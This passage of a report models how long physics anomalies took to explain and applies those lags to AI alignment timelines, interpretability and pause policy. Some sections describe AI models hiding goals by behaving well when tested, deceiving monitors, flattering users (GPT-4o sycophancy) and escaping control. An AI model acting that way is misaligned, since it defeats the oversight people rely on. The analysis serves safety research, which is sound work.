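The estimated median lag is 25 years, and it stays the same if turbulence is excluded. Disputed dates also change it only slightly. For example, the median is 24 years if the Londons' 1935 theory counts as the explanation of superconductivity.

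Thirty percent of the anomalies were explained within a year, but that share depends heavily on the starting dates. Fission took over four years to explain if the count starts with Fermi's surplus half-lives, and pulsars took almost three if it starts with the unexplained radio source in the Crab Nebula. With those dates the share falls to 10 percent, though the median lag is still 25 years.

The choice of cases affects the results more than the dates do. If historians have forgotten ten other anomalies that each took physicists a year to explain, adding them would cut the constant-rate half-life from 31 years to 14 and the median from 25 years to one.

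### Why a constant rate fits badly

At a rate of 0.022 a year, about 2 percent of anomalies should be explained in their first year, but three of the ten were. If the model were right and the cases were a random sample, the chance of three or more would be about one in 900.

The anomalies seem to be of two kinds, some explained quickly and others that take much longer. During their first year, the ten anomalies were open for a combined total of about 8.4 years, and physicists explained three of them, a rate of 0.36 explanations per anomaly per year. The other seven were open for another 351 years in total, and physicists explained five, a rate of 0.014. The rate was therefore about 25 times as high in the first year as afterwards. At the later rate, an anomaly still open after its first year had a half-life of about 49 more years.

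| Years since the anomaly was reported | Kaplan–Meier, share still open | Constant rate | Separate rate after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 98% | 70% |
| 14 | 60% | 73% | 58% |
| 25 | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| 56 | 13% | 29% | 32% |

The model with two rates fits much better than the model with one for the first few decades. This is expected because the split at one year came from looking at the data. Neither model matches the last row, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate there depends on only three anomalies.

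Schindler's list of Nobel discoveries, which was not compiled for this report, shows the same pattern. If all anomalies were explained at the same constant rate, the mean lag would be 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the median. For the list's 19 surprises it is 13 times the median, because many of the lags are very short and a few are long. Mathematical conjectures fit a constant rate better, but perhaps only because those settled quickly never became famous enough to be listed on Wikipedia.

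### A rule without a rate

One could also forecast from a puzzle's age alone. Suppose that someone comes across a puzzle at a random moment in its life, so that its present age T is equally likely to be any fraction of its total lifetime L. The puzzle will last more than t further years if L is greater than T + t, which means that the fraction T/L is less than T/(T + t). The chance of this is

T/(T + t)

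The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this kind of argument in 1993. The rule is *scale-free*, meaning it contains no typical time such as a half-life. A puzzle of any age has an even chance of lasting as long again. The chance that a puzzle T years old will be explained in the coming year is roughly 1/T, which falls from about 10 percent at ten years to 1 percent at a hundred. Sleeping beauties behave somewhat similarly. In earlier work, van Raan found that the chance of a deeply neglected paper awakening falls as a power of the number of years it has slept.

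The rule and the constant rate give very different forecasts for young puzzles.

| Present age in years | Chance of staying open ten more years, constant rate of 0.022 | Chance of staying open ten more years, scale-free rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 40 (cuprates) | 80% | 80% |
| 143 (turbulence) | 80% | 93% |

The ten anomalies do not support the scale-free rule at young ages. Seven were still open after one year, and under the rule about half of those should have been explained within the next year. None was explained for another 13 years. This gap is partly due to the choice of cases. Turbo codes, for example, took between three and eight years to explain but are not on the list because they belong to engineering. The rule fits better at greater ages. Five anomalies were still open after 25 years, and about half of those should be explained by year 50. Two were,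 two stayed open longer, and the cuprates, which are still unexplained, will reach year 50 in ten years.

The rule also assumes that people ask about a puzzle at a random moment, but they often ask as soon as they hear of it. When physicists met in New York in March 1987, superconductivity in the cuprates had been known for six months. The scale-free rule would have given it about a 1 percent chance of still being unexplained in 2026, while the constant rate, estimated without the cuprates, gives 37 percent. The scale-free rule does better on pulsars. A month after the discovery paper, it would have given a 67 percent chance of an explanation within two more months, and the constant rate less than half a percent. Gold's explanation came in May. A forecaster who could tell in advance which kind of puzzle each one was would have done better than either rule.

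## What the comparison implies for alignment timelines

An explanation of a deep learning puzzle that takes 25 years to find could still come in time for alignment if developers need 30 years to build the systems whose safety depends on it. If they need only two years, just the quickest explanations would come in time. Applying the lags of past anomalies to alignment therefore also requires a forecast of AI progress, and forecasters changed their forecasts considerably during 2026.

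### Forecasts of AI progress

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives forecasts for the arrival of an *automated coder*, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier over the previous three months, mainly because AI systems had improved at programming faster than they had expected.

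In November the group shortened its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

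The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

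Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that these would change their main conclusions.

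Others who read the same report are less sure about 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 percent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates to superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds, but calls the extrapolation naive.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but progress could be much slower. In August, before METR's report, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave an 80 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2035 if development went as fast as technically feasible, leaving a 20 percent chance that it would take longer. The calculations below therefore also use 2050 to illustrate a long wait.

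Forecasts also differ because they concern different milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. AI could take over AI research well before it reaches that level, and this earlier milestone may matter more for alignment. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

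### The chance of an explanation by each date

The ten anomalies counted earlier gave a rate of about 0.022 explanations per open anomaly per year. At that rate, the chance that a given puzzle is explained within t years is

1 − exp(−0.022t)

which is about 4 percent for two years and 41 percent for 24. The table below also uses the lower rate of 0.014, which fits anomalies that have already been open for a year, and the scale-free rule, which depends on a puzzle's age. Amodei dates the early period of mechanistic interpretability from 2014, so the question of how trained networks work inside is about 12 years old on that count.

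| Explained by | Years from the end of 2026 | Rate of 0.022 | Rate of 0.014 | Scale-free rule, puzzle 12 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| End of 2028 | 2 | 4% | 3% | 14% |
| Mid-2030 | 3.5 | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| End of 2036 | 10 | 20% | 13% | 45% |
| End of 2050 | 24 | 41% | 29% | 67% |

The rate's confidence interval corresponds to a half-life of 16 to 72 years. This gives a 2 to 8 percent chance within two years (by 2028) and a 21 to 65 percent chance within 24 years (by 2050). The chance by 2028 is therefore low across the whole range, but the chance by 2050 could be well above or below one half.

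The answer is very different for a quick puzzle. Fission, pulsars and the fractional quantum Hall effect were open for about 1.35 years between them, which is a rate of 3/1.35 ≈ 2.2 a year. At that rate, the chance of an explanation within two years is 99 percent. (This exaggerates, because these three cases count as quick only because physicists explained them quickly.) Since nobody can reliably tell in advance which puzzles are quick, suppose that 30 percent of new ones are, as in the sample, and that the rest have a rate of 0.014. The chance for a new puzzle is then

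0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 32 percent

within two years. If the puzzle has already been open for two years, the chance that it is a quick one falls to about half a percent, and the chance of an explanation in the next two years falls to about 3 percent.

The puzzles most relevant to alignment are old. Researchers have been asking since at least 1995 why training finds solutions that work on new data. They may well explain some surprise in next year's models within months, though, as they partly did with the edge of stability.

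AI could raise the rate of explanation. An even chance of an explanation within two years would require a rate of ln 2/2 ≈ 0.35 a year, about 16 times the historical rate. Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR found that the company's overall progress had only about doubled. Doubling the rate of explanation would raise the two-year chance from 4 to 8 percent. METR's figure also measures the models' capabilities rather than how well people understand them, and faster capabilities research brings the deadline closer.

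### Amodei's race

In 2025, Amodei described the problem as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic within 5 to 10 years. That is far more optimistic than the historical rate, which gives a 10 percent chance of success within five years and 20 percent within ten. If "bet strongly" means 80 percent within ten years, it implies a rate of 0.16 a year, about seven times the historical one.

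He was extrapolating from recent progress in his own field, which is reasonable when that progress is fast. A year before he wrote, researchers could not follow a language model's intermediate steps. By 2025, researchers at Anthropic could trace some of them. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activate a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads the model to answer Austin.

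Amodei also wants less than a full theory. He compares his goal to a brain scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what caused it. If such a scan is enough, the 46 years it took to develop a microscopic theory of superconductivity is the wrong comparison, and the time it takes to develop a good instrument might be a better one.

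Anthropic has tried a small version of this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the organisers of such an exercise know what the flaw is. If a scan of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be safe, or it may have a problem that the scan cannot detect. Telling which is true requires some understanding of how networks represent things like deception.

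Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) supports the field but judged that it had not come close to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a mechanistic analysis of the network. Potts's assessment is over a year old, and companies may have unpublished successes, but as recently as 2025, scanning a network for problems had no clear practical success.

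### A decade for ten problems

Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of learning mechanics could solve their ten open problems within the next decade. At the historical rate, each problem has about a 20 percent chance of being solved in ten years, so we would expect about two solutions. But the problems are related, so a single theory might solve several at once, as quantum mechanics explained the spectrum of hydrogen and the behaviour of ordinary metals within a few years. The number solved could therefore easily be as low as zero or as high as eight.

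Even complete success would not provide a theory of a large language model. Simon and colleagues say that building up to one will take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories", which explain one part of the technology well enough to be useful. But one of their open problems is how to define the features that networks learn, and solving it would directly help interpretability.

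The decade they give for a theory ends in 2036, years after the dates from AI Futures. If they are right and AGI takes until 2050, the field would have 14 years to turn the theory into safety methods. If AI Futures is right, the theory would come too late for the first dangerous systems.

### How much understanding safety needs

Partial theories can be useful long before complete ones exist. The Londons' equation described how superconductors expel magnetic fields, and BCS theory explained why 22 years later. Developers already use scaling laws that nobody can derive to plan training runs. Simon and colleagues think that a theory identifying the right variables would also help governments regulate AI, because things that people cannot describe clearly are hard to regulate.

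For ordinary faults, a developer can get some assurance with no theory at all. Suppose that a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when p is more than about

3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the model fails less than 0.03 percent of the time. That is good enough for many products. But a model that handles a billion requests could still fail on up to 300,000 of them, and some failures are much worse than others.

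The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model with a hidden goal might pass every test because it behaves well only when it has no opportunity to do harm or when it can detect a test. A phenomenological theory fitted to its past behaviour would not reveal the goal either, so researchers would have to look for it in the network itself.

Even a mechanistic theory of AI that predicts every laboratory result might fail the first time a system has the power to escape control, when there may be no second attempt. Some people who are pessimistic about alignment argue that scientists' theories of complicated systems often go wrong when first applied in a very different setting. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit but would badly misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the discrepancy in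 Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs that the theory would fail in some settings.

Developers can partly address this problem by giving a system slightly more freedom at a time in a secure environment, comparing each result with the theory's prediction and stopping if the two disagree. This makes each extrapolation smaller, but the last step, from a system that cannot take over to one that can, may still differ in kind from the earlier ones.

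### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

According to Simon and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability has recently split into an *ambitious* camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a *pragmatic* camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. A pragmatic researcher might look for a feature that is active when a model lies and use it as an alarm, without explaining the rest of the network.

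If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, the historical lags favour the pragmatic camp, because a full theory will almost certainly not be ready by then. The ambitious camp has a realistic chance of success if AGI arrives around 2050, and researchers might then regret having spent 24 years only on short-term fixes.

But pragmatic tools depend on assumptions that only a theory can justify. Simon and colleagues list several, including that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, that it is located in particular parts of the network, and that it matters for only a small share of inputs. An alarm for lying depends on at least the first. If a network represents some lies in another way, the alarm won't go off, and nobody will be able to tell those lies from honest answers. Learning mechanics might show when such assumptions hold. That would be a much smaller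 achievement than a full theory, but it might be the most useful one for safety in the near term.

### Slowing capabilities

People who expect a long lag have responded with three policies. One is to slow AI down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

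In 2025 Amodei suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. At the historical rate of 0.022 a year, two extra years would add only about four percentage points to the chance of explaining a given puzzle, and a 50% chance would require a 31-year pause. Short pauses make more sense if a specific tool is nearly finished, as Amodei thought, or if companies need the time for other work, such as improving security.

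Developers would also have to keep to a pause, and competition could prevent that. Amodei wrote that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical pressure will make any slowdown essentially impossible. Competition within one country matters too. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before while Amodei, its chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down.

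Someone would also have to decide when to lift the pause. If several research groups had tested theories of how AI systems work, regulators could follow the scientific consensus. Without such theories, officials would have to choose between companies' competing safety claims, and pessimists about alignment doubt that officials could tell a real solution from a false one. A long delay in explaining how these systems work is therefore a reason to want a pause, but it also makes it harder to know when to end one.

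### Funding theory now

Another policy is to put much more money and talent into theory now, since it takes so long to produce results. Potts thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories, and Amodei has asked academics and scientists from other fields, especially neuroscientists, to work on interpretability. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory people can understand would be valuable even if AI systems take over much of the research, because people will need a way to oversee those systems unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves.

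The benefit of adding theorists depends heavily on the deadline. If doubling their number doubled the rate of explanation, which is the most one could hope for, the chance of explaining a given puzzle would rise from 4 to 8 percent over two years, but from 41 to 65 percent over 24. Funding theory is therefore mostly a bet that the most dangerous systems are still decades away. It also risks backing theories that are tied closely to today's networks and could become obsolete. When deep learning took over computer vision in the early 2010s, it displaced most of the methods that researchers had spent years refining.

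Theory may also advance the capabilities of the systems it is meant to make safe. Simon and colleagues list faster training and better performance for the same computing power among the practical benefits of theory. Pessimists about alignment expect the gains in capability to come first, because a researcher who sees how a network works will notice its inefficiencies before learning how to change its goals. This is plausible but not certain, because research on whether a network's good behaviour will persist in new situations need not show how to rebuild the network more efficiently.

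### Doing without theory

The remaining option is to rely on methods that work whether or not anyone can explain the network. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would invest heavily in adversarial testing by large, varied teams of people and AI systems, and would rely on those teams for his main risk assessments in the near term. Almost all the safety gains he could point to had come from such tests, adjustments to training and careful design of the surrounding software.

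This is the only one of the three policies that does not depend on a short lag or a late deadline. The objection is that it is weakest against deception, and Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as AI is used in more important and more adversarial settings. He would therefore also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, so that another method is ready when they do.

That plan assumes that the tests will keep working until interpretability can replace them. At the historical rate, the chance of explaining any particular puzzle is about 20 percent if the tests last ten years and about 4 percent if they last two. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. On these figures, a plan that works in 2027 cannot depend on a theory that does not exist yet, though a plan for 2050 can reasonably include one.
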